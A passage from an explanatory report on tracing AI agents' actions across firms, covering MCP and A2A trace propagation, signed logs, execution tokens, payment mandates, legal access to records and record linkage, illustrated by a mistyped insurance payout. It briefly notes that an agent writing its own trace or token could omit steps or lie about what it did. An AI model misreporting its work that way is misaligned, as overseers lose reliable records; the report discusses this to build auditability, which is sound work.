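      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
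    }
  }
}
```

The payment firm's server reads the traceparent value and opens a span whose parent is the agent's span, as it would for an ordinary web request.

Web headers can't always carry the identifier, because many MCP messages don't travel over the web. Often the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output, which are text channels without headers. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, points out that `_meta` works for both kinds of connection.

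The client could instead pass the trace context when it starts the server. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) describes this method for programs that launch one another, such as a workflow runner that starts a shell, which starts a build tool. The launching program puts the identifiers in environment variables, which are settings it passes to the program it starts. This suits a program that does one job and exits, but an MCP server may keep running and handle many jobs, and the Model Context Protocol specification allows clients to mix unrelated requests on one connection. Each request therefore needs its own trace context. Dapr had the same problem with its long-lived connection.

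The names of the three fields have to match exactly. MCP normally recommends that developers prefix their own metadata names, but SEP-414 makes an exception for these three. If one library wrote `traceparent` and another looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the value would arrive but the receiver would ignore it. Cole (2025) made the same argument for the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, which now reserves the same names. A mismatch is still possible when other software sits between the client and the server. For example, a gateway from IBM passes the context to MCP servers in HTTP headers, and a server that checks only `_meta` could miss it.

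A trace identifier in `_meta` also helps with retries. Under the July revision, if a connection breaks before the response is complete, the client must resend the request with a new request identifier. Both requests could have the same trace-id. A tool call that the client repeats after getting a person's answer could also share the original call's trace-id.

In 2025, Eckel needed low-level code to join the page-fetching server's trace to the agent's. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, the protocol's Python library now joins the traces automatically if both sides use it. The library also creates a span for every message the server receives, but these spans aren't collected until the server's operator installs software to export them. A firm could therefore accept the insurer's identifier on every call and keep no spans from those calls.

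SEP-414 carries only identifiers and baggage between firms. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) shows the server's span nested under the client's, but this view is possible only with the shared store that Volkov and Eckel describe.

### Requests between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give tasks to another. It mostly runs over HTTP, so trace context can travel in ordinary headers, as the protocol's guidance recommends.

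Developers can add features to A2A through extensions, and two extensions for tracing take opposite approaches. The one from Aion sends the trace context in web headers where possible and otherwise in the request's metadata. Only identifiers and baggage reach the receiving agent, which must not return any trace data. Operators have to match up the records in a shared logging or tracing system, which two separate firms may not have. A receiver may also ignore or replace identifiers from senders it doesn't trust.

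Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, describe an extension that returns a record of the work to the caller. The receiving agent lists each tool it used and each agent it called, in a structure called a ResponseTrace. If one of those agents also supports the extension, its own list can go inside. For the insurance payment, the insurer might get back something like this:

```
payment firm's agent
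├── fraud-check tool
└── bank's agent
    └── transfer tool
```

These steps do much the same job as OpenTelemetry spans, and the insurer doesn't need access to the payment firm's trace store. Each branch stops at the first agent that doesn't support the extension. The payment firm's agent writes its own account, so it could leave out an embarrassing step. A signature would prove who wrote the account but not that it was complete. If the list comes back with the reply, it can't include anything that happens afterwards, such as the driver's bank returning the money the next day.

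### What other firms send back

A firm that won't share its steps can still return an identifier. The W3C has drafted a response header, "traceresponse", for this purpose. If the payment firm starts a new trace, it can put its own trace-id in the reply, and the insurer's software can save that value on the payment span. With the header, each firm would have a reference to the other's trace, whereas under Datadog's "restart" setting only the receiver has one.

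Many services already return their own identifier. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, include a request identifier in the headers of each reply from their models, and customers can quote it to the support desk. The payment number in the "accepted" reply works the same way, even after the payment firm has deleted its trace. But a returned identifier is useful only if the caller's software saves it.

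Some providers have gone further and started to send customers the spans. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta on 14 October. The customer enters the address of a tracing tool, which then receives a span for every agent turn, model call and tool use, with its duration, token counts and identifiers. This covers direct calls to Claude models as well as agents that Anthropic hosts. An insurer that uses a hosted agent could see which tools the agent called and in what order without asking Anthropic.

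The two firms' spans also need shared trace context to form a single tree. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the customer's application passes its trace context to the agent program through environment variables. The agent's spans then appear inside the application's trace, and the agent passes the context on to any shell commands it runs. But the agent ignores incoming trace context in sessions where a person types to it directly, so those runs stay separate.

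The export can also fail unnoticed, because by default the SDK's agent keeps working and discards the spans if the tracing tool is unreachable. The export also omits the content of the agent's work unless the developer chooses to include it. These defaults vary even within one company. According to Anthropic, when a customer has traces from Claude's add-ins for Microsoft Office sent to its own systems, they include prompt text and tool inputs and outputs.

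Other companies are making similar changes. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, put its own tracing into open beta in October. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's tracing accepts and forwards traceparent headers and records spans for steps such as security rules, caching and routing. According to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, the customer instead requests the record of a whole agent session, including its messages, model calls and actions.

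| Method | What crosses the boundary | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-414 | identifiers and baggage | both firms' software |
| A2A with headers | identifiers and baggage | both firms' software |
| A2A with ResponseTrace | a list of steps, sent back to the caller | every agent in the chain |
| Response header | the receiver's identifier | the receiver sends it, the caller saves it |
| Anthropic's export | spans | the customer sets the destination |
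| Salesforce's export | a session's full trace | the customer requests it |

In the last two rows, a supplier gives a customer records of that customer's own agents. This is easier to agree on than sharing records between organisations that have no contract with each other, such as an insurer and a bank.

### Emails, tickets and approval links

People can't be expected to copy a 55-character traceparent value by hand, so when work passes through a person, the software on either side has to store the trace context and retrieve it when the person responds.

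For email, the insurer can use the existing Message-ID. When the agent emails the driver to ask for photographs, it saves the Message-ID with the identifiers of its current span. The driver's reply includes that Message-ID in its In-Reply-To header. The mail intake program looks it up, starts a new trace and adds a span link to the span in which the agent sent the question. Mail programs generally don't copy unfamiliar headers into replies, so a custom header with the trace context would be simpler but would usually be lost.

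The link breaks if the driver starts a new email, or forwards the question to a partner who answers from another address. A claim number in the subject line is a useful backup because it normally survives forwarding, but it is lost if someone pastes only part of the text into a new message. People can also create a false link. A driver with two claims might ask about the second by replying to an old email about the first. The intake program would then attach the question to the wrong claim, and an investigator might never doubt the link.

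A ticket can store the trace context in a hidden field. The agent fills in the field when it opens the ticket. When the adjuster saves the repair price, the ticketing system sends the price and the stored identifiers to the agent. This works well unless someone copies or merges tickets. If a colleague duplicates the ticket for a second damaged car, the copy may keep the hidden field, and the second claim's work will then appear in the first claim's trace. Merging two tickets can leave work missing from a trace, because the software may keep only one set of identifiers.

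An approval link can contain a random code that the insurer's software has matched to the agent's paused run. When the adjuster clicks "approve", the software uses the code to connect the click to the agent's request. The page should still require a login. Otherwise, if the adjuster forwards the email to a manager, the manager's approval could be recorded as the adjuster's. Opening the link shouldn't count as approval, since some email security programs open links automatically to check them.

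Approvals are easier to connect when the person gives them inside the agent's own program. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, exports a record of whether the user approved or rejected each action, or whether the program went ahead under existing permissions. A shared identifier connects this record to everything else that followed from the same prompt. A session keeps its identifier when it resumes, but its event numbering restarts, so Anthropic advises sorting events by time first.

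For telephone calls, a short claim number works better than a trace-id because people can say it aloud. If its last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others with the Luhn formula that payment cards use, a computer can detect any single wrong digit and nearly all swaps of neighbouring digits. The adjuster could give the garage the claim number, and the garage could write it on the estimate. An investigator could then ask the garage for the estimate with that number and find the figure of 4,900.

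However, the claim number wouldn't have prevented the error. A check digit would catch a swapped 4 and 9 in a claim number, but these digits were swapped in a price, which has no check digit.

### Payments and open banking

Some industries have carried identifiers between firms for years. An international payment may pass through several banks, each with its own reference number for it. To trace a missing payment, a bank once had to ask the next bank in the chain, which would ask the one after that. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, therefore introduced the Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR), a random identifier of 36 characters. The first bank creates it, and the later banks must pass it on unchanged.

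Swift made the UETR compulsory for its main types of payment message in November 2018, even for banks that hadn't joined its tracking service. A central database, the Tracker, collects status reports under each UETR. Since late 2020, banks have also had to report the outcome of customer payments they receive, such as whether they credited the account or rejected the payment. This helps when a payment continues on a domestic network that can't carry the UETR, because the last bank on Swift can still report that it passed the payment on.

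Through this system, banks share the UETR and a few facts about status, timing and fees, but not their internal records. That is enough to find out where the money is. It wouldn't help with the wrong repair price, because a UETR begins when a bank creates the payment, and by then the 9,400 looks like any other amount.

The Financial-grade API, an OpenID Foundation security standard, is used in open banking, where customers let other companies connect to their bank accounts. It defines a header called "x-fapi-interaction-id", in which the company calling the bank can send a random identifier. If the company doesn't send one, the bank creates it. The bank must log the identifier and return it in its response, so both firms have the same value for the same request, and the company can quote it if something goes wrong.

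This avoids much of the trouble with accepting an outsider's trace-id. The bank logs the caller's identifier but keeps control of its own traces, so a caller who sends the same value a thousand times can't merge a thousand of the bank's traces into one. But the identifier covers only one request between two firms. A customer's visit might involve ten requests with ten different identifiers, and the header doesn't show how they are related.

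### Telephone calls

Internet telephone systems mostly set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). SIP gives each call an identifier, but equipment along the route often ends one leg of a call and starts another with a new identifier. RFC 7989, a 2016 standard, added a Session-ID header that is meant to pass through such equipment unchanged. The header has two halves, one from each telephone.

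The two halves make a transfer traceable. Suppose the adjuster calls the garage's front desk and the desk transfers the call to a mechanic. The identifier changes from adjuster–desk to adjuster–mechanic, and the adjuster's half, which stays the same, links the two conversations. If the insurer's telephone system saved the Session-ID in the ticket, an investigator could later use it to find the call in both firms' telephone logs.

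This would show that the call took place and how long it lasted, but not what anyone said. It also works only if every company along the route passes the header on unchanged, and SIP works without the header. A small garage that uses a mobile phone may not have a call log that an investigator can search.

### Orders for US securities

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is probably the closest example of what an investigator of AI agents would want. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring the CAT, a single record of orders for shares and options from the customer's instruction to the trade. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

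No single identifier has to travel the whole way. Suppose a customer places an order with broker A, which passes it to broker B:

1. Broker A gives the order its own number, A17.
2. When A sends the order to B, it attaches a routing number, R5.
3. Broker B gives the order its own number, B88, and records that it arrived with R5.
4. Both brokers report to a central database by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day.
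5. The database matches the two reports by R5, the date, the security and the two brokers' codes, and gives the whole chain a common identifier.

If broker A reports R5 and broker B doesn't, the database can flag the unmatched report. The firms then have until the third trading day to correct their reports. Ordinary distributed tracing has no such check, because nobody expects a matching record.

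The plan for the CAT allowed firms an initial error rate of up to 5%, with the aim of reducing it to 1%. Even small rates add up over long chains. At 5%, a chain with four links would be complete 81% of the time, as with the software links in the insurance claim, and at 1% this would rise to 96%. (The plan counts faulty reports rather than broken links, so this is only a rough guide.)

Conversation has been difficult to capture in the CAT too. In November 2020, the SEC temporarily exempted several types of communication from reporting, and it renewed the exemption in 2023. It covers some prices that brokers and market makers call out on exchange floors, telephone discussions with clients that may include firm bids and offers, and unstructured messages, such as chats and texts, that the firms' order systems don't capture. Firms had argued that converting all this into structured reports would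 be extremely burdensome. So even though the CAT has legal force behind it, and the industry already records many of its calls, the SEC made an exception for the kind of exchange that the adjuster had with the garage.

### Why some identifiers spread

The UETR and the CAT had advantages that most identifiers for agents lack:

| | Who has to use it | Who matches the records | What happens if it is missing |
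|---|---|---|---|
| UETR | banks sending the main payment messages on Swift | Swift's Tracker | Swift's network rejects the message |
| x-fapi-interaction-id | banks that follow the standard | the two firms, by comparing logs | the bank creates one |
| Session-ID | nobody, unless a contract requires it | whoever has the call logs | the call goes ahead |
| CAT routing number | US brokers and exchanges | the central database | the firm has to correct its report and may face a fine |
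| SEP-414 | nobody, unless a contract requires it | a shared trace store, if there is one | the tool call goes ahead |

A mandate seems to matter most where the firm that passes on the identifier gains little from doing so. A bank in the middle of a payment chain has to change its software, but the main benefit goes to the sender and the recipient. MCP also relies on tool servers to pass on the identifier, but doesn't require them to. Penalties make a mandate harder to ignore. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has imposed fines in the millions of dollars for CAT reporting failures.

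The small size of all these identifiers also helps. A random UETR reveals nothing about the customer on its own, so banks have little reason to remove it. Baggage is harder to justify because it can include names or account details, and Aion's extension includes a warning to developers not to put secrets or personal information there.

These cases don't prove that a mandate or a central database is enough. Payments and securities orders were already highly standardised, and both industries had powerful central bodies before the identifiers existed. AI agents do much more varied work, and no single body sees all of it. A database that matched every agent's actions across every firm would also be an obvious target for attackers.

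An insurer can copy some of these arrangements without waiting for a regulator. It can require the payment firm by contract to log the insurer's trace-id and return the firm's own. It can also refuse to settle repair bills that don't have a claim number, much as many companies reject invoices without a purchase-order number. With the claim number on every estimate, a program could check each evening for approved claims that have no estimate from a garage. If the program also compared amounts, it would find 4,900 on the estimate and 9,400 on the ticket, possibly before the agent had sent the money.

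## Joining records that each organisation keeps for itself

With a shared identifier, an investigator can ask the payment firm for the right records. The firm still has to agree to hand them over, and the investigator has to trust that nobody there has changed them. Each firm can keep its own part of the record, called a segment, and release it when there is a reason to join the segments, so solving these problems doesn't require a shared live trace.

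### X-Trace

Fonseca, Porter and colleagues proposed this arrangement in *X-Trace* (2007), more than a decade before OpenTelemetry existed. Their system adds a task identifier to a request, and each program or device that handles the request files a report under that identifier. Each administrative domain keeps its own reports and decides whether to share them, so the person who starts the trace doesn't automatically receive them. If a customer can't open a web page, the home network's reports go to the customer, the internet provider's to its support centre, and the website's to its operator.

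A request can also carry the address of someone who would like to see the reports. A firm can reply with a link to a page where the reports are stored, and require a login so that it can show different visitors different amounts of detail. The payment firm might let the insurer see that it held a payment overnight for a fraud check, but let only a regulator see which rule triggered the check.

Fonseca and colleagues ran their three main examples of X-Trace inside a single domain, so they didn't test sharing between firms. The closest example was a photo website that returned a trace link with each page, which visitors could open from a button in their browser. In a separate test, reporting cut a web server's capacity by 15%, from 764 to 647 requests per second. X-Trace also can't show whether a firm edited its reports before sharing them.

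### Three controls for joining segments

Reid and colleagues recommend three controls for organisations whose agents work together under agreed rules. The first is a shared way to check who is responsible for each agent, because otherwise a joined record could refer to an agent that no participant recognises. The second is a log in which any later change is visible. The third is that each organisation signs the record of what its own agents did.

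The log and the signatures use standard cryptography, which the payment of 9,400 can illustrate. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash (the short code computed from the content) of the one before it. The end of the insurer's log might look like this, with invented four-character hashes (real ones often have 64):

| Record | Content | Previous record's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | adjuster approves 9,400 | e20b | 7c1e |
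| 42 | agent instructs payment firm to pay 9,400 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 43 | payment firm replies "accepted" | a93f | 52d0 |

Suppose someone at the insurer later changes the amount in record 42 to 4,900. The record's hash is no longer a93f, so it doesn't match the value in record 43. The person could update record 43 as well, but that would change its hash too, so they would have to update every later record in the log.

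The insurer controls the whole log, so it could still rewrite every record from 42 onwards and produce a consistent chain. To make this detectable, someone else needs a copy of a recent hash. If the insurer sends its latest hash to the payment firm every evening, anyone who compares that copy with the log will notice a change to any earlier record.

The payment firm keeps its own chain. The agent's instruction arrives with the hash a93f, and the firm includes this hash in its first record of the payment. An investigator who receives both segments can recompute the hashes, find a93f in both and conclude that both firms' records describe the same instruction for the same amount.

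Each firm signs its segment with a private key that only it should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that this private key produced the signature and that the segment hasn't changed since.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key committed to these exact records. The payment firm can't later deny receiving an instruction for 9,400 unless it argues that somebody stole its key. But as Reid and colleagues note, a signature doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. The payment firm could also leave the overnight fraud check unrecorded and sign everything else, because a hash chain exposes a deleted record but not one that nobody wrote. Every record in the insurer's signed segment would still have the mistyped 9,400, and the signatures might make investigators less likely to question the figure.

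### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype that applies these techniques to agents. For each action, the prototype records what the model proposed, which policies the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the information the agent used, the software versions and who delegated the task. If another firm's agent delegated the task, the record includes the hash of that agent's own record, as in the a93f example. The prototype leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

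The recorder groups events into batches, usually of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each batch by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. A firm can then prove that a record belongs to a batch by revealing about seven hashes instead of the other 99 records. The recorder can also encrypt each event's content with a separate key, so a firm can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

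The recorder publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and no single firm can rewrite. The hash serves the same purpose as the insurer's evening message to the payment firm.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer costs and which kinds of tampering it reveals:

| | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With blockchain |
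|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per event (millionths of a second) | 20 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Storage per event (bytes) | 272 | 477 | 512 | 512 |
| Edited records detected | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log detected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed edits to the last record, because no later record contained its hash. The bottom row covers a firm that keeps two versions of its log and shows each to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so a reader can identify the false one only by comparing it with a hash that the firm has already published.

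Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These are projections from 100 transactions on a test network. The recorder also adds very little delay compared with the seconds a language model may take to answer, so cost and speed are unlikely to be the main obstacles.

There is less evidence about real disputes. Most of the tests used simulated work, and the only real traces were 38 events from coding agents, none of them approvals or delegations. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, even the plain logs were enough to establish what had happened. The blockchain added a way for an outsider to check the record without trusting either side's key or server.

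Firms with a contract may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an agreed timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler for two firms that have already agreed on an auditor. The insurer and the payment firm could easily agree on such a service or log. A blockchain makes more sense for firms that had no agreement before the dispute began.

The prototype isn't designed to guarantee a complete record. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the log contains no sign of the gap. The blockchain also doesn't store the content of the records, so if the payment firm deletes its records after 30 days, the published hash will prove that a record existed but nobody will be able to read it.

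### Signed tokens

Another approach is to send a signed record along with each request. *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) describes a token for this, and was submitted as a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. After each task, the agent signs a token that identifies the agent, the type of task and the earlier tasks that this one depended on. The token can also include hashes of the task's input and output, so it doesn't have to reveal either.

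In Nennemann's example, a bank's agent analyses the risk of a trade while a credit-rating agency's agent assesses the borrower. The bank's compliance agent then signs a token that lists both tasks as parents, before another agent makes the trade. Such a token could also list the agent's paused run and the adjuster's approval as parents, since both lead to the payment, and no span link would be needed.

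Ordinary tracing continues when a link is missing, but with Nennemann's tokens, the receiver must reject a token if it can't find every listed parent, and it must not do the requested work. A gap would therefore stop a payment, and somebody would have to investigate. That may be reasonable for a large payment, but few firms would want it for every database query.

Long waits are awkward under this design because a token should expire 5 to 15 minutes after the agent issues it. The adjuster may take three days to approve the claim. By then the earlier token is too old to resend, so the receiver would have to find it in a stored ledger. Nennemann recommends such a ledger for regulated work but doesn't require one.

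The agent writes its own token, so it can lie about what it did. It can also leave out a parent to hide what influenced it, and Nennemann acknowledges that no mechanism can force an agent to list every parent. An independent ledger and outside auditors could make both harder. Nennemann submitted the proposal as an individual in February 2026, and it expired in August without a second version.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a different kind of token that is much closer to becoming a standard. It is short-lived and carries the details of a request through an organisation's systems. When the adjuster approves the claim, the insurer's token service could sign a token containing the adjuster's identity and the amount, and each later program could check that nobody had changed the 9,400. The IETF's working group has reached consensus on the draft and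 plans to submit it for final review in December 2026.

Transaction tokens control what programs may do, but they make a weaker record than one might expect of signed tokens. Programs must not log a complete token, because a thief could reuse it or read personal data in it. They can log its contents without the signature, but then the log entry does not prove who issued the token. They can also log a hash of the token, which an investigator can match against the token service's own records.

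A transaction token also works only inside one trust domain, a group of systems with common security rules, so it can't accompany the instruction to the payment firm. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell, 2026) proposes a way around this. The insurer's authorisation server would exchange the token for a new one containing only what the payment firm is allowed to see. The payment firm's server would accept the new token because the two firms had set up mutual trust beforehand. This would keep the insurer's internal details private, but both firms would still have to log the exchange so that the chain could be reconstructed afterwards. The proposal is an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted.

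### Payment mandates

Payment companies are working on a signed approval that other firms can check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is for agents that buy things on a person's behalf. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Each mandate has a receipt, and the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

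An ordinary approval record stays with the firm that collected the approval, so the payment firm has to trust the agent's claim that a person approved. With a mandate, the other firms receive the approval too. The same idea could apply to an insurance payout, even though it isn't a purchase. The adjuster would sign a mandate to pay 9,400 to the driver for this claim, and the agent would send it with the payment instruction. If the agent asked for 94,000, the payment firm could refuse. If a dispute arose a year later, both firms would have the same signed approval.

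The signed amount would still be wrong. To catch the error, the insurer could accept only payment mandates linked to an estimate signed by the garage, and have its software compare the two amounts.

Reid and colleagues suggest two further safeguards for transactions between agents. The agents on both sides would confirm the terms in a structured form before committing, and the transaction would then wait for a set period so that a person could intervene. The confirmations would also give an investigator a matching record from each firm.

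The protocol is still in development. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated it in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning both contributions into specifications. The involvement of competing card networks should help the standard succeed. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without standardisation, agent payments could split into incompatible systems.

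### Who can demand a segment

Investigators can't use even a perfectly signed segment unless they are allowed to see it. The simplest way to get access is a contract that specifies which records the payment firm must keep, for how long, how quickly it must produce them and at what price. A customer with a contractual right can still wait weeks for each answer, as the Post Office's dealings with Fujitsu showed. Reid and colleagues also advise organisations to agree on a joint response plan before any incident.

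Some laws require such terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help with incidents, either free or at a price set in advance. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must also give the financial firm a right to inspect and audit the supplier. An insurer could use these terms with the company that hosts its agent, but not with a garage.

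Regulators can demand records from firms that have no contract with each other. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can ask providers for the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling car claims. Only the authorities have this power, so an insurer can't use it to get another firm's logs.

Courts can order disclosure too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, and the defendant then has to prove otherwise. Poor access to records would therefore hurt the firm that holds them, which is unusual.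 The court may also require the defendant to present digital evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a large volume of raw spans might not be enough.

The Directive wouldn't help with the payment of 9,400. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. Its disclosure rules also apply only between the parties to a lawsuit and leave disclosure by other firms to national law. If an agent's mistake injured someone and a tool provider outside the case held the key records, the injured person would depend on the local court's powers to get them.

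In this claim, the driver may have better access to the records than the insurer. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data any organisation holds about them, normally free and within a month. An estimate for the driver's car would probably count as personal data, so the driver could request records from both the garage and the insurer and find 4,900 in one and 9,400 in the other. Drivers are likely to ask only if they have been underpaid.

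### Tracing robocalls

US telephone companies already join separate records on request, to find out who is behind illegal automated calls. A call may pass through several carriers, and each one knows only which carrier handed it the call and where it sent the call next. The number on the recipient's screen is often false. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) registered the Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, to coordinate the search. A trace works like this:

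1. The group gets details of a suspicious call, including the number called and the exact time.
2. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which company it came from.
3. That carrier looks up the call in its own records and names the previous carrier.
4. The group puts the same question to the previous carrier, and continues until it reaches the one whose customer made the call, or the US carrier that let the call in from abroad.

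Carriers do not have to give each other access to their records. Each one answers a single question about a single call, and only the group assembles the whole chain. Since January 2024, the FCC has required carriers to answer within 24 hours, so tracing a call that passed through five carriers should take no more than five days. An agency that subpoenaed each carrier in turn could need weeks or months.

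Each trace depends on every carrier in the chain, so the FCC can remove carriers that don't cooperate from a database of approved carriers. Other US carriers must then refuse calls from the removed carriers. A firm that ignores a question about an agent's work rarely faces a comparable penalty.

The system also works because carriers already keep call records for billing and routing, and because a telephone call follows a single path. An agent's task may instead branch out to a dozen services and come back together. The group also traces only a small fraction of calls. In the early 2020s, it traced a few thousand a year, while Americans received billions of robocalls a month. This is enough to find the companies behind the largest campaigns.

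US carriers also use signatures. Since 2021, large carriers have had to sign the caller's number on calls over internet-based networks, so the group can go straight to the carrier that signed. But the signature is lost when a call crosses older equipment. It also shows only that a carrier vouched for the number, and a fraudulent caller can use their own number.

A trace ends with the customer who made the call. If that customer is a company whose employee misunderstood an instruction, the carriers' records won't show the misunderstanding.

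### Standards, hosts and longer chains

A traceback group for agents would need records that every firm's software could read, but firms have no agreed format yet. Three separate IETF drafts on carrying identity or authority between organisations appeared in July 2026 alone: *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026), *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026) and *Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments* (Sharma, 2026). In Sharma's draft, each organisation checks the previous signature and adds its own before passing the information on. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends transaction tokens to agents, but the extension doesn't record the order of tasks, as Nennemann points out about an earlier version.

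Some competition between proposals is normal at this stage, and most IETF drafts never become standards. The risk is that large vendors will build incompatible versions into their products before a standard is agreed. Reid and colleagues note that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

Somebody would also have to run the shared parts. If the insurer hosts the log, the payment firm has reason to distrust it, and vice versa. A blockchain can hold the hashes, but the firms still need a place to store the content, and rules for releasing it. Agents' identities need a trusted issuer too, and an agent that someone runs on their own computer may have none. Such an agent could cause trouble under one name and come back under another. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made certificates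 nearly universal by issuing them automatically. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on that role.

Joining records is even harder in longer chains, because there may be nobody who knows all the participants. The insurer knows its payment firm but not which other companies that firm uses, so it can't write a contract that covers them all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person allowed and let people contest it afterwards. The documented deployments include systems run by a single organisation, where the records should be easiest to access.

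If the 9,400 never reaches the driver, the insurer can demand the payment firm's segment under its contract with that firm. The next records belong to the driver's bank, which has no contract with the insurer and is allowed to discuss the account only with the driver. At the start of the claim, the garage probably has no signing key or hash chain, so its estimate would be an ordinary unsigned document.

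## Inferring the missing links afterwards

The garage and the insurer may use different numbers for the same repair, and the insurer's phone log has no ticket numbers at all. An investigator can still compare such records and work out which ones probably belong together. Researchers in several fields have developed methods for this, and most of them follow the same steps:

1. List the pairs of records that could belong together, such as every price entered on Tuesday with every call made on Tuesday.
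2. Score each pair on its times, its content and the people involved.
3. Choose the assignment that fits best overall, since a single call is unlikely to have supplied the prices for ten claims.
4. Report how certain each match is, and leave a record unmatched if nothing fits.

### Scoring a telephone call against a ticket

Record linkage is the matching of records about the same person or thing in different files, such as a census and a hospital register, when they share no identifier. The standard method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. As *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains, it gives each pair of records a weight:

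weight = log(m / u)

Here m is the probability of the observed comparison result if the two records belong together, and u is its probability if they don't. If the comparisons are independent, their weights can be added. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

In the insurance claim, the phone log shows a call that ended at 14:10, and the adjuster entered the repair price at 14:12. An investigator could ask three questions about these two events. The probabilities here are invented, but an insurer could estimate its own from past claims.

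| Question | m | u | Weight if yes | Weight if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the adjuster who entered the price make the call? | 90% | 5% | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Did the call go to the garage named in the claim? | 80% | 2% | +5.3 | −2.3 |
| Did it end less than five minutes before the entry? | 60% | 1% | +5.9 | −1.3 |

All three answers are yes, so the total is 15.4. These agreements are about 43,000 times as likely if the call supplied the price as if it didn't. But if staff made 400 calls that day and exactly one supplied the price, the odds for any given call start at 1 to 399. Multiplying by 43,000 gives about 108 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If the call had instead gone to a number the insurer didn't recognise, perhaps a mechanic's mobile, the total would be 7.8 and the probability 36%.

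Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person reviews the rest. For any chosen error rates, the rule sends as few pairs as possible to review. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective.

The 99% depends on the three comparisons being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the adjuster handles one town and a fifth of their other calls go to this same garage. If the adjuster made the call, the answer to the second question is then much weaker evidence, and the probability falls to about 92%.

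Scoring each pair separately can also link one record to several others. If the adjuster entered a price for another car from the same garage at 14:13, the 14:10 call would match both tickets equally well. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to accept the best pair, remove both records from the pool and repeat. But if the adjuster had discussed both cars in one call, this method would wrongly leave the second ticket without its call.

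### Matching software requests by their timing

Timing alone can be enough for software. Ashok, Harsh and colleagues (2024), in *TraceWeaver*, set out to rebuild traces for programs that don't pass on trace context. Network monitoring shows when each request reaches a program and when the program sends requests of its own, but not which incoming request caused which outgoing one. Their system, TraceWeaver, works it out as follows:

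1. It learns which other programs each one calls, and in what order, by replaying single requests in a test environment.
2. For each incoming request, it lists the outgoing requests that began after it arrived and finished before the program replied to it.
3. It estimates the usual delay between an incoming request and the outgoing one it causes.
4. It scores each candidate by how typical its delay would be.
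5. It picks the combination with the best total score, without using any outgoing request twice. It then re-estimates the delays from these matches and repeats the process.

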